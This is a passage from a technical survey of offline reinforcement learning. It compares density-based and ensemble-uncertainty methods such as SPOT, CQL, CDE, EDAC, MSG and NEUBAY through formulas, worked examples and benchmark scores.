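SPOT, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, puts the density straight into the policy's training objective. The policy π learns to minimise the average, over logged states, of

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ · log β(π(s)|s)

The constraint behind this formula requires a minimum density in every state, but Wu and colleagues replace it with a minimum on the average across states to make the problem solvable. If the log-density is 1 in nine of ten states and −20 in the other, the average is −1.1. A policy with these values would meet a threshold of −2, although its action in the tenth state is practically absent from the dataset.

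Even among actions well inside the support, the penalty also favours the more common ones. Suppose 2 kilowatts is worth 10, 3 kilowatts is worth 10.1, and λ is 0.1. The penalised values are 9.99 and 9.87, so SPOT keeps the family's usual setting of 2 kilowatts. As with the proximal penalty that Buckman and colleagues criticised, this result doesn't change as the log grows. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the gradual penalty with a step, which is zero inside the support and λ outside it. A step fits BEAR's argument better, but it needs a more accurate density model because a small density error near the boundary switches the whole penalty on or off.

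SPOT's density model is a variational autoencoder, which can't compute log β exactly and gives a lower bound:

log β(a|s) ≥ average of log p(a|z, s) − KL( q(z|a, s) ‖ p(z|s) )

Here z is the compressed code, q is the encoder's distribution over codes, and p(z|s) is a standard normal distribution. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the action well, and the second is large when the action needs an unusual code. Averaging over more codes inside the logarithm tightens the bound, but Wu and colleagues found this didn't improve the scores, so they use the loosest version. The scores don't show whether the looser bound already ranked the actions well enough or the remaining errors came from something else.

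Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a lower bound isn't good enough, particularly when the behaviour policy's actions fall into several separate clusters. As an extreme example, suppose a family always uses either 1 or 3 kilowatts, equally often. A single bell curve fitted to those records peaks at 2 kilowatts, which the family never used. An autoencoder is more flexible, but it can also assign too much density to the space between clusters.

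Their method, CPED, uses a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network f that turns actions into simple random noise. Because the network is invertible, the density has an exact formula:

log β(a|s) = log p_noise(f(a)) + log |det ∂f/∂a|

The determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the action. Zhang and colleagues train the flow to give the logged actions high density and to generate actions that a second network, trained to tell generated actions from logged ones, misclassifies as logged. They argue that maximising density alone spreads probability too widely.

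CPED then lets the policy choose any action within the region the model classifies as safe, including actions between the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it can find the optimal values, and they report higher returns than earlier methods on standard tasks. However, the model can still be wrong even though its density has an exact formula, and an action inside the region is safe only if the value network generalises well there.

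In a later comparison, Jiang, Jiang and Tan's *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists SPOT's average scores as 78.8 on the 15 locomotion datasets and 59.9 on six AntMaze tasks.

### CQL's implicit penalty

CQL (conservative Q-learning), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises rare actions without any density model. It adds a term to the value network's training that pushes down the estimates of actions the current policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. In a single state, the loss is

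α · [ Σ over a of μ(a|s) · Q(s, a) − Σ over a of β(a|s) · Q(s, a) ] + ½ · Σ over a of β(a|s) · [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

where μ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimates. If each action has its own estimate, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · [ μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ]

The density appears in the denominator without being estimated, because the Bellman error affects an action's estimate only as often as the log contains that action. Suppose μ gives equal weight to 2 and 3 kilowatts, and the family's shares are 90 and 10 per cent respectively. CQL lowers the estimate for 3 kilowatts by 4α and raises the one for 2 kilowatts by 0.44α. The Bellman error does not constrain the estimate for an action that never occurs, so only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values stops that estimate from falling indefinitely.

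CQL's penalty depends on proportions rather than counts, so at a fixed α it is the same for a hundred evenings as for a million. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, CQL averaged 67.4 on locomotion and 36.3 on AntMaze, well behind SPOT on both. The relative gap was widest in one of the large mazes, where CQL scored 3.2 and SPOT scored 36.3. CQL is still a standard baseline because it is simple.

### Conservative Density Estimation

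A density of actions given the state ignores how rare the state is, which was the weakness that the combination lock exposed in BCQ. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*, work instead with d(s, a), a pair's discounted share of a policy's decisions. Their method, CDE, looks for the d that maximises

Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) − α · D(d ‖ log)

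where D grows as the ratios between the policy's shares and the log's shares move away from 1. The solution must satisfy two constraints. The visits to each state have to be consistent with the transitions that lead there, and for every unrecorded action

d(s, a) ≤ ε · ν(s, a)

where ν spreads probability evenly over the unrecorded actions in logged states. An action counts as unrecorded if it is more than about one standard deviation from the recorded ones, according to a fitted model of the behaviour policy. In the experiments ε is 0.03, so the optimal solution spends at most 3 per cent of its time on unrecorded actions. Earlier theory assumed that the concentrability coefficient was bounded, whereas CDE limits the corresponding ratio directly in the region without data.

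The cap distinguishes recorded actions from unrecorded ones, but not an action with one record from an action with a hundred. Only the term D limits how heavily the policy relies on a rare record, and its weight was just 0.001 in the maze tasks.

CDE is related to OptiDICE, the method that COptiDICE extends to handle costs. CDE and OptiDICE both solve for visit ratios instead of repeatedly maximising over estimated action values. This should help when rewards are rare, because repeated maximisation needs a long chain of Bellman updates to propagate a single reward back to the start. Cen and colleagues tested CDE on Maze2D, Adroit, and locomotion datasets with altered rewards. The altered datasets give a reward of 1 to the top quarter of trajectories by original total reward and 0 to the rest. The locomotion columns average results over the medium and medium-expert datasets for the three robots.

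| Method | Maze2D score | Locomotion with sparse rewards, % successful | Locomotion with original rewards, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | 163.4 | 85.0 | 76.7 |
| OptiDICE | 137.3 | 76.1 | – |
| IQL | 46.3 | 63.5 | 80.0 |
| CQL | 7.7 | 42.5 | 82.3 |
| BCQ | 33.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |

CDE scored below CQL and IQL with the original rewards, which arrive at every step. Much of its large lead elsewhere therefore comes from how it handles sparse rewards. OptiDICE, which has no cap on unrecorded actions, also did well on the sparse tasks.

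Cen and colleagues varied the cap in the mazes, and their results support the same conclusion. Loosening it tenfold lowered the average score from 163.4 to 155.2, still well above OptiDICE's. Tightening it a hundredfold cut the score in the largest maze from 210.0 to 51.6 because the agent got stuck partway to the goal.

### Training on 1 per cent of the log

These comparisons used full datasets, where OptiDICE's lack of a cap matters least. To test the methods on scarce data, Cen and colleagues retrained each one on random samples of 1, 3, 10 and 30 per cent of the trajectories for Maze2D and for the locomotion tasks with sparse rewards.

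CDE had the highest score in mazes of every size. On the medium locomotion datasets, it beat most of the other methods, and its advantage was clearest with 3 per cent of the data or less. OptiDICE nearly matched CDE on several full datasets, but its performance fell sharply as the data shrank. On the medium-expert datasets, CDE performed about as well as OptiDICE and IQL for HalfCheetah and Hopper and beat every other method for Walker2d. It also had higher success rates there with a small share of the data. Cen and colleagues give these results only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

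The comparison with OptiDICE is the most informative. When a small log misses most of the actions available in a state, CDE's cap limits how much a policy relies on the missing ones, while nothing in OptiDICE's objective does. The two methods performed differently in the conditions where the cap should matter.

CDE also differs from OptiDICE in that it trains only on states from successful trajectories when it extracts the final policy. This must help when few trajectories succeed. Cen and colleagues varied the cap on full datasets but not on the small samples. Running CDE on 1 per cent of the data with a loose cap would show how much of its robustness comes from controlling density.

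The samples were also very small. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so 1 per cent of its medium dataset is ten trajectories, of which two or three would typically be successful. About one in 18 random samples would contain none. Results from five seeds could depend heavily on which trajectories were sampled.

Sampling trajectories at random thins the whole log, so counts fall a hundredfold while densities hardly change. The experiment therefore shows that CDE performs better with a small log, but not that it can tell sparse regions from dense ones within the same log.

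Adroit's human datasets are small even without subsampling. On the pen-twirling task, CDE scored 72.1 with a standard deviation of 15.8, compared with 71.5 for IQL, 68.9 for BCQ and 63.9 for plain imitation. Every method scored below 10 on the hammer, door and ball tasks, where avoiding unrecorded actions can't make up for missing information about how to do the task.

Cen and colleagues also prove a two-term bound on CDE's loss. One term shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of records, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. The other depends on how far the log's states differ from those an optimal policy would visit, and it doesn't shrink as the log grows.

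### Steering back to familiar states

All these methods try to stop a policy from leaving the data. A gust of wind or a slightly wrong action can still put the agent in a state that the log barely covers, and a method that only restricts actions gives it no particular reason to return. Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), which Jiang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, rewards actions that lead to states with high density in the log. The policy is trained to maximise

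average of Q(s, a) + α · average of R(ŝ, a)

where ŝ is a logged state with random noise added, to imitate being knocked off course. R is an estimate of the log-density of the state that would follow, clipped at a threshold so that the policy seeks *enough* density instead of the densest place it can reach. Without some such limit, an agent might behave like RaMDP in the earlier grid experiment and sit where data are plentiful.

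The method uses one model both to predict the next state and to estimate its density. One encoder turns the state and action into a code, another turns the actual next state into a code, and training makes the two codes match. A decoder reconstructs the next state from either code.

DASP averaged 89.0 on the 15 locomotion datasets over four seeds. EDAC, a leading ensemble method, averaged 82.9, and OSR, an earlier method for recovering from unfamiliar states, averaged 86.2. On AntMaze, DASP averaged 68.6 and SCAS, another recovery method, averaged 68.5. This difference is negligible given DASP's standard deviations of 3 to 9 points on the individual mazes.

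To test recovery directly, Jiang and colleagues pushed the simulated robots with forces of three strengths. DASP had the highest score in seven of the nine settings. They report that it lost 13 per cent of its normal score on average, compared with 12 per cent for OSR, 14 per cent for a third recovery method, SDC, and 20 per cent for RORL, an ensemble method designed for robustness. DASP's loss is closer to 15 or 16 per cent when calculated from the normal scores in the paper's main comparison. DASP scored well in this test mainly because its normal scores were high, and OSR lost a smaller share of its score.

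The density score was also higher on average for the actions of a well-trained policy than for random actions. For Hopper, the averages were 0.47 and 0.19, and the other robots showed similar gaps. Random actions are easy to recognise, however, so a harder test of whether the score separates good actions from bad ones would use plausible actions that end badly.

The density term's contribution is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues don't report a run without it. They tried seven values of its weight α on the medium datasets, from 0.01 to 100, and chose 0.05 or 0.1. Even at 0.01, DASP scored 66.0 on HalfCheetah, 104.8 on Hopper and 101.6 on Walker2d, compared with EDAC's 65.9, 101.6 and 92.5. Much of DASP's lead over EDAC on these datasets may therefore come from the rest of the algorithm.

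Results with smaller logs are also inconclusive. With 200,000 to 800,000 steps of medium data, DASP beat OSR, and both of these recovery methods far outperformed SPOT. But DASP's lead over OSR grew with the amount of data, which would be surprising if its density estimates mainly compensated for scarce data. Even the smallest of these logs was 20 times the size of Cen and colleagues' 1 per cent samples.

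*CDSA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the trained policy unchanged. It learns which small changes to a state or action would increase its density, and adjusts each action in that direction as the agent runs. The comparison is cleaner because the same policy can run with and without the adjustment. The average score rose for policies from both IQL and another method, POR, and success rates on AntMaze rose by up to 40.5 per cent. This is better evidence that density itself helps, though the averages appear only in a bar chart and two adjustable settings control the size of the adjustment.

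### Comparing the scores

The averages above cover different sets of tasks, so the table compares most of the methods on the same six datasets, the medium and medium-expert ones for each robot. The scores for SPOT, EDAC and CQL come from Jiang and colleagues' comparison, and the other scores come from the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | What it estimates | All 15 locomotion datasets | Same six datasets |
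|---|---|---|---|
| DASP | density of the next state | 89.0 | 106.5 |
| Learned codes | pseudo-count of the pair | 83.3 | 95.9 |
| EDAC | disagreement in an ensemble | 82.9 | 98.6 |
| SPOT | density of the action | 78.8 | 88.2 |
| GPC | pseudo-count of the pair | 78.5 | 90.0 |
| CQL | no explicit estimate | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| CDE | long-run share of visits | – | 76.7 |

Learned codes are slightly ahead of EDAC on 15 datasets and behind it on six, and the order of SPOT and GPC also reverses. CDE is last here despite its strong results on sparse rewards. Since the methods also differ in their base algorithms, the ranking is weak evidence of which kind of density works best.

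Copied baseline scores add further errors. Cen and colleagues' CQL scores average 82.3 on these six datasets, five points higher than those in the table. On Hopper's medium-replay data, Jiang and colleagues list 88.7 for CQL and 100.6 for PBRL, while Shen and Huang list 35.9 for CQL, 88.7 for PBRL and 100.6 for the next method in their table. The numbers appear to have been shifted one column to the right, because the averages that Shen and Huang print for CQL and PBRL are correct only with Jiang and colleagues' figures. Chen and colleagues then copied the 35.9, which lowered CQL's average in their comparison to 65.1.

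Another problem is how the settings were chosen. Shen and Huang's penalty strength ranges from 0 to 70 across tasks. It is 0 for HalfCheetah's random data, so GPC scored 31.0 there without any count penalty. For each of the three medium datasets, Jiang and colleagues report the best score from the seven weights they tried. On Walker2d, using the weight that suited the other two robots would have lowered the score from 108.6 to 100.0. Someone with only logged data couldn't tune a method this way. Cen and colleagues are more careful and use the same settings for every task in a family.

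Even a perfectly fair benchmark comparison would measure only the final policy's reward. A poor density estimate can produce a high score if it happens to keep the policy near good demonstrations, while too strong a penalty can lower the score even when the estimate is accurate. Testing whether density identifies bad value estimates requires comparing density with the errors in those estimates.

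## Benchmark results for methods that estimate uncertainty

In their 2020 review, Levine and colleagues judged that methods that constrain the policy generally outperformed methods that rely on uncertainty estimates. A policy tends to exploit any uncertainty estimate that is too low. By 2021, that judgement no longer held on D4RL's locomotion tasks. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues beat CQL, previously the strongest method on the benchmark, by raising one hyperparameter of a standard online learning algorithm.

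### The lowest of many estimates

The algorithm, SAC, trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in the Bellman target, to offset the usual bias towards overestimates. SAC-N trains N networks instead. They start from different random weights and learn from the same log. Leaving out a small bonus that SAC gives for varied actions, the target is

target = r + γ · min over j of Q_j(s′, a′)

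where a′ is the action that the current policy proposes in s′. The policy in turn learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high.

In the heating example, suppose five networks estimate the value of the best recorded setting at eight o'clock as 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2. The log doesn't contain full power, so they have to extrapolate, and their estimates for it are 5, 9, 15, 19 and 27. Full power has the higher average, 15 against 10, but the lower minimum, 5 against 9.8, so the policy picks the recorded setting. The seven o'clock target is then 0.9 × 9.8 = 8.82, close to the correct 9. The method doesn't need to count records or model the family's habits.

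Taking the minimum amounts to subtracting a multiple of the networks' standard deviation. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, then

average minimum ≈ mean − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · standard deviation

where π is the number 3.14 and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiplier is 0.60 for 2 networks, 1.56 for 10 and 3.03 for 500. Going from 10 networks to 500 doesn't quite double the penalty.

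SAC-N needed up to 500 networks on some tasks, but at most about ten on HalfCheetah. On Hopper's medium data, it scored 0.8 with two networks and 100.3 with 500. Across 18 locomotion datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL in An and colleagues' own runs and 49.9 for plain imitation. Its policies also chose actions farther from the recorded ones than CQL's did.

### Making the networks disagree

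SAC-N needs so many networks on Hopper because their estimates tend to rise together as the action changes. Suppose three networks all value 2 kilowatts at 10, and their estimates rise by 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 for the next kilowatt. At 3 kilowatts, which the family never used, the lowest estimate is 12.9. That is only 0.1 below the average, so taking the minimum hardly penalises the choice. If the estimates changed by −1, 3 and 7 instead, the average would be the same but the lowest would be 9.

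An and colleagues work this out for small steps away from a recorded action a. Assume that the networks agree at a, and that each network's gradient there (the direction in which its estimate rises fastest) has length 1. At a distance k from a, in a direction w, the variance of the estimates is about

k² · wᵀ V w

where V is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way. If every pair has a similarity of at least 0.97, it follows that the standard deviation is at most 0.17k in any direction, while the estimates rise by about 0.98k in the direction they share. To cancel that rise, the penalty's multiplier would have to be more than 5, and even 500 networks supply only 3.

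EDAC, introduced in the same paper as SAC-N, adds the average cosine similarity between pairs of the networks' gradients to the training loss, multiplied by a constant η, so that training makes the gradients less similar. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the 18 datasets and needed fewer than 50 networks on Hopper. A thousand training steps took 30.8 seconds and used 1.8 GB of memory, compared with 44.1 seconds and 5.1 GB for SAC-N with 500 networks. CQL, which has no large ensemble, took 38.2 seconds and used 1.4 GB. The added term helped most on the dataset of 5,000 recorded steps of human pen-twirling, where SAC-N scored 9.5, imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

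However, EDAC's diversity term creates part of the disagreement that EDAC penalizes. The derivation implies that the standard deviation grows in proportion to k, the distance from a recorded action, and the diversity term applies equally to every record, regardless of how many neighbours it has. Close to the data, EDAC's penalty therefore behaves much like a penalty on distance from the recorded actions, with η setting its strength.

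Beeson and Montana (2023), in *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning*, increase disagreement in another way, by adding an imitation term to the policy's training. Without this constraint, the policy keeps choosing unrecorded actions, and the networks' estimates for those actions end up fairly close together. The imitation term keeps the policy near the recorded data, so it chooses fewer unrecorded actions and the networks' estimates for them are more spread out. By the formula above, ten networks with a standard deviation of 1.94 produce the same penalty as 500 networks with a standard deviation of 1. The method uses ten networks and the same settings regardless of data quality. One of the most successful ensemble methods therefore relies partly on keeping the policy near the data.

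### Shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N and EDAC give all their networks the same target. In 2022, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that this can make a supposedly cautious estimate too high. They compare two rules, using the mean minus one standard deviation as the cautious estimate:

shared: every network's target is r + γ · (mean − standard deviation) at the next state

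independent: network j's target is r + γ · Q_j(s′, a′), and the method subtracts the standard deviation only when it chooses actions

Sharing targets can raise an estimate that the penalty is meant to lower, because networks generalise between pairs. Suppose that raising the training target for record B by 1 lowers the prediction for another pair, A, by 0.8. Flexible models often produce such negative links. Suppose also that the networks' standard deviation is 1 at A and 4 at the pair that follows B, and that the discount factor γ is 0.5. The shared rule subtracts 4 from the value of the pair after B, which lowers B's target by 2 and raises the prediction for A by 1.6. After subtracting A's own penalty of 1, the estimate for A is still 0.6 higher than it would be without any penalties.

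With independent targets, each network passes on its own error, high or low, and the method measures the spread of their estimates at the end. If the errors in the two places are unrelated, the standard deviation at A is √(1² + 1.6²) = 1.89. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this rule never adds a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks.

To check how easily the problem arises, they also generated random logs of 25 records, with 30 numbers each for the state and the action, and used linear models to evaluate a fixed policy. Of 1,000 simulations, excluding those where learning would have diverged, 221 gave at least one state-action pair a bonus instead of a penalty. The example is deliberately extreme, because 25 records leave most of a model with 60 features undetermined.

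The paper that introduced MSG, which trains each network in an ensemble on its own independent target, compared it with IQL and with versions that share targets across the ensemble. On the six AntMaze tasks, MSG with 64 networks averaged 83.6, compared with 63.0 for IQL. The shared-target versions differed from MSG by only two lines of code, but they failed completely on the harder mazes with either 4 or 64 networks. On the locomotion tasks, sharing the mean minus the standard deviation across four networks did worse than using no ensemble. Sharing the minimum matched MSG with four networks but did significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64.

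That last result is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' finding that more networks with a shared minimum do better. The two groups used different base algorithms and settings, and the effect of ensemble size seems to depend on them. The AntMaze results are clearer, perhaps because the task's single reward has to pass through hundreds of updates, along with any error in the penalty.

Even with independent targets, policies still needed to stay near the data, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a CQL-style term to the value networks' training. This term could be necessary when the log held only expert decisions, because networks trained without examples of bad actions can't predict their results. It also helped where the dynamics are chaotic, as in Hopper and Walker2d.

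### Caution that varies from state to state

Most of these methods apply one penalty strength to a whole task. *UNIQ*, by Upadhyay (2026), builds on IQL and varies its level of conservatism by state. IQL sets a state's value between the average and the highest value of the actions recorded there, and a higher τ moves it closer to the highest. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 8 and half are worth 12, the state's value is 10 with τ = 0.5, 10.8 with τ = 0.7 and 11.6 with τ = 0.9.

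UNIQ trains three value networks at each of three levels of τ and takes the standard deviation σ(s) of the middle three. It then sets

u(s) = σ(s) / q̂

τ(s) = 0.5 + (τ_max − 0.5) / (1 + exp(5 · (u(s) − 1)))

With τ_max = 0.9, a state with u = 0.5 gets τ = 0.87, and the example state has a value of about 11.5. With u = 2, τ is almost exactly 0.5 and the value falls to 10.0. UNIQ also subtracts κ · σ(s′) from the next state's value in the Bellman target.

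The scale q̂ comes from conformal prediction, a technique for setting error margins from held-out data. Upadhyay sets aside 20 per cent of the log, measures the gap between V(s) and r + γV(s′) for each of those records, and sets q̂ to the value that 90 per cent of the gaps fall below. The technique guarantees that a new record from the same source will have a gap below q̂ at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee is an average over the whole log and doesn't cover the networks' disagreement in any particular state. Upadhyay describes q̂ as a global rescaling. UNIQ divides the disagreement in every state by the same number, so the calibration can't change which states look more uncertain than others. Random outcomes also widen the gaps, so for a given amount of disagreement UNIQ is less cautious in a noisier environment.

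On nine locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. UNIQ beat IQL on all nine, by between 0.1 and 8.1 points, over three seeds. (EDAC's average of 85.2 above covers 18 datasets, including the difficult random ones.) UNIQ used 250 MB of memory, about a tenth of the 2,500 MB that Upadhyay estimates for EDAC from its design. The ratio is approximate, since An and colleagues measured 1.8 GB for EDAC on other hardware.

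Tests of UNIQ's components are less encouraging. UNIQ scored higher with κ = 0 than with a fixed penalty of κ = 1.0 on both Walker2d's medium data (82.5 against 77.4) and Hopper's medium-replay data (58.1 against 13.7). Upadhyay takes the κ = 1.0 scores as evidence that no single strength suits every task, but the same setting, κ = 0, was better on both datasets. UNIQ's final settings use κ = 0 for Hopper's medium-replay data and 0.5 for most other datasets, so a person still sets much of the caution for each task.

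On Hopper's medium-replay data, the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1 without calibration, but much of that drop may be due to the penalty. The run without calibration used κ = 1.0, and the complete method scored only 13.7 with that setting. The most informative variant had one network per level. Because σ measures how much the networks' outputs differ, it is zero everywhere in this variant, and every state gets the same τ. This version averaged 59.1 on the four test datasets, compared with 59.4 for the full method.

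All these tests used one seed, and they must differ from the main runs in some other way. UNIQ's main score on Hopper's medium-replay data was 101.6 over three seeds. If the run that scored 59.3 were one of them, the other two would have to average about 123, far above an expert's score. UNIQ's overall gain over IQL may be real, but these tests don't show that disagreement between networks produced it.

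### Switching policies at decision time

A method can also leave training alone and use its uncertainty estimate only when it has to act. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy with an ensemble of ten value networks and another by imitation. In each state, both propose an action, and the system takes the ensemble policy's action if

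median Q of its action − f · standard deviation ≥ median Q of the imitator's action

Suppose the ensemble policy proposes full power, with a median estimate of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, and the imitator proposes the family's usual setting, with a median of 10. With f = 0.5, full power scores 10.5, so the system chooses it. With f = 1, full power scores 9, so the system chooses the usual setting.

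Neggatu and colleagues compute the factor f from the log as a whole. They divide the standard deviation of the recorded trajectories' total rewards by the largest total, and make f larger when this ratio is small. They call the ratio aleatoric uncertainty, but it mostly reflects how varied the recorded behaviour was, so it works as a rough measure of coverage. A log from many different policies would have a high ratio even if outcomes involved no chance.

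On 12 locomotion datasets, switching averaged 87.2 with the same settings throughout, against 74.7 for the ensemble policy alone and 65.2 for imitation. On AntMaze, switching averaged 68.8, although both policies failed in all but the smallest mazes. The results on the expert logs show both the benefit and the limit of the method. The last column of the table gives results for Beeson and Montana's approach, which includes the imitation term in training.

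| Expert log | Imitation | Ensemble alone | Switching | Ensemble trained with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 | 100.4 |
| Walker2d | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 | 113.2 |
| Hopper | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 | 112.2 |

On Hopper, the system scored 37.8, but it could have scored 110.6 by always following the imitator. It fell short because its ten networks gave similar estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain. Neggatu and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the narrowness of the data. The disagreement signal therefore failed on a log with almost no variety, where warnings about unfamiliar actions are most needed. The coverage measure helped to compensate. Holding f fixed instead of using that measure lowered the Hopper score to 25 and the Walker2d score from 105.4 to 80.9.

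### Penalties inside a learned simulator

The methods described so far learn values directly from the log. *Model-based* methods first use the log to train a simulator that predicts the next state and reward, then train the policy in the simulator. The policy can then try sequences that aren't in the log, but it can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that full power heats the house at no cost, the policy will learn to use full power.

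MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, deal with this by training several simulators and comparing their predictions. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · disagreement between the simulators about (s, a)

Under MOPO, if the predicted indoor temperatures after an hour of full power have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and λ is 0.5, the simulated hour earns 1.5 less reward. MOReL applies a very large penalty when the simulators disagree by more than a threshold, which sends the simulated run into a "halt" region. Below the threshold, rewards are not reduced, so the policy can use those simulated experiences at full value while learning never to enter the halt region. MOReL's rule resembles the density filter that gives rarely recorded pairs a value of zero, while MOPO's resembles a penalty that changes gradually.

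Both penalties are based on the simulator's uncertainty about a single step. If an action with low uncertainty leads to an unfamiliar state, the penalty therefore applies only later in the simulated run.

### The case against explicit conservatism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether unfamiliar actions should be penalized. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, which first appeared in December 2025, treats each simulator in an ensemble of 100 as a possible version of the real world and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy takes the history of the current episode as input, so it can infer during use which version it is in.

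Ni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two slot-machine arms. The log covers only arm 0, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as large for arm 1 as for arm 0, so a strong enough penalty makes the policy always choose arm 0, which wins about 50 of 100 pulls. A policy trained without a penalty tries arm 1 and then settles on the better arm. If it spends 10 of the 100 pulls on this test, it wins about 90 times when arm 1 pays out 90 per cent of the time and about 46 times when arm 1 pays out 10 per cent of the time. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but testing arm 1 makes sense only where ten bad pulls are acceptable. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

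Removing the penalty brings back the inflated estimates that it was there to control. NEUBAY's answer is to simulate much further ahead. After H simulated steps, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H · Q(state reached, next action)

and only the last term relies on the value network. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 100 too high adds 95 to the target after 5 steps but only 7.6 after 256. Simulation errors also accumulate over long runs, so NEUBAY ends a run when the simulators' disagreement exceeds the largest value found anywhere in the log. Unlike MOReL, it attaches no penalty to stopping.

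Stopping runs more cautiously, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged data, lowered NEUBAY's average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, because shorter runs rely more on the value network. The same uncertainty estimate can therefore help or harm, depending on what the method relies on after stopping a run.

NEUBAY's 80.1 compares with 83.6 for the best conservative rival, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for MOPO. It did much worse than the best model-based rival on AntMaze, with 28.8 against 64.9. Across 33 datasets from four groups of tasks, it had the highest average score on seven. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by the quality of the recorded decisions and by coverage:

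| Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|
| low quality | 5 of 11 |
| medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

Narrow coverage was associated with weak results even for a method that never penalises unfamiliar actions. However, five of the 15 narrow datasets come from AntMaze, which is also hard for other reasons, including sparse rewards and ground contacts that are difficult to simulate.

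Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed the locomotion average (79.8 and 80.4 for the two smallest strengths), but a large one lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely across datasets. A well-chosen penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, while a small one cut the average on four AntMaze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0. A practitioner with only logged data would have to guess whether a penalty would help or hurt. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's other settings for each dataset by running policies in the real environment, as is common on these benchmarks.

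### Combining density with uncertainty

Density and disagreement can do different jobs in one method. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, use density to decide *which* actions to penalise and disagreement to decide *how much*. Their method, DURL, works as follows:

1. It samples actions from the current policy at recorded states.
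2. A normalizing flow, the kind of model that CPED uses, estimates the density of each sample.
3. It sets aside the N samples with the highest density, on the grounds that they probably resemble the log.
4. For each of the others, it trains the value networks towards Q(s, a) − ω · H(s, a), where H is the networks' standard deviation.

A related penalty with its own multiplier, β, applies to the ordinary Bellman targets. DURL adjusts both multipliers during training. It adjusts ω by minimising ω times the gap between the target and the current estimate. That gap equals ω · H, so DURL is minimising ω² · H, which steadily shrinks ω towards zero. For the sampled actions, Wang and colleagues' "dynamic estimation" is therefore a penalty that starts strong and weakens during training.

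DURL averaged 84.5 on the 15 locomotion datasets. PBRL, which also penalises sampled actions by ensemble disagreement but doesn't filter them by density, averaged 75.0. EDAC isn't in the comparison, but its published scores on the same datasets average 82.9.

More useful evidence comes from adding only the density filter to three existing methods:

| Method | Alone | With density filter |
|---|---|---|
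| CQL | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| PBRL | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| MCQ, which gives unrecorded actions mildly conservative targets | 78.8 | 83.0 |

The filter raised 43 of the 45 individual scores, over four seeds. PBRL already had an ensemble, so its gain suggests that density added information that the ensemble's disagreement had missed. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that PBRL also penalises sampled actions that the log covers well, which damages good estimates. If so, the filter would help by removing caution where data are plentiful.

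The filter ranks samples by density instead of applying a fixed threshold, so it always keeps N of them, even if the policy has moved so far from the logged data that none resemble it. On Walker2d's medium data, N = 100 worked better than 50, 600 or 1,100, and the fading penalty contributed more than the filter.

The labels on such methods can be misleading. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, use a Morse network, which gives each state-action pair a score M between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of recorded pairs and lowers that of random actions. In its simplest form, their method multiplies CQL's penalty by 1 − M, so an action with a score of 0.9 gets 10% of the full penalty and one with a score of 0.2 gets 80%. They call 1 − M epistemic uncertainty, but the network is trained without rewards or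 value estimates, so the score measures how closely a pair resembles the logged data. By the definitions used here, the method is density-based. It also uses an expert's comparisons of pairs of actions, information that ordinary offline methods don't have.

### Choosing between the two kinds of method

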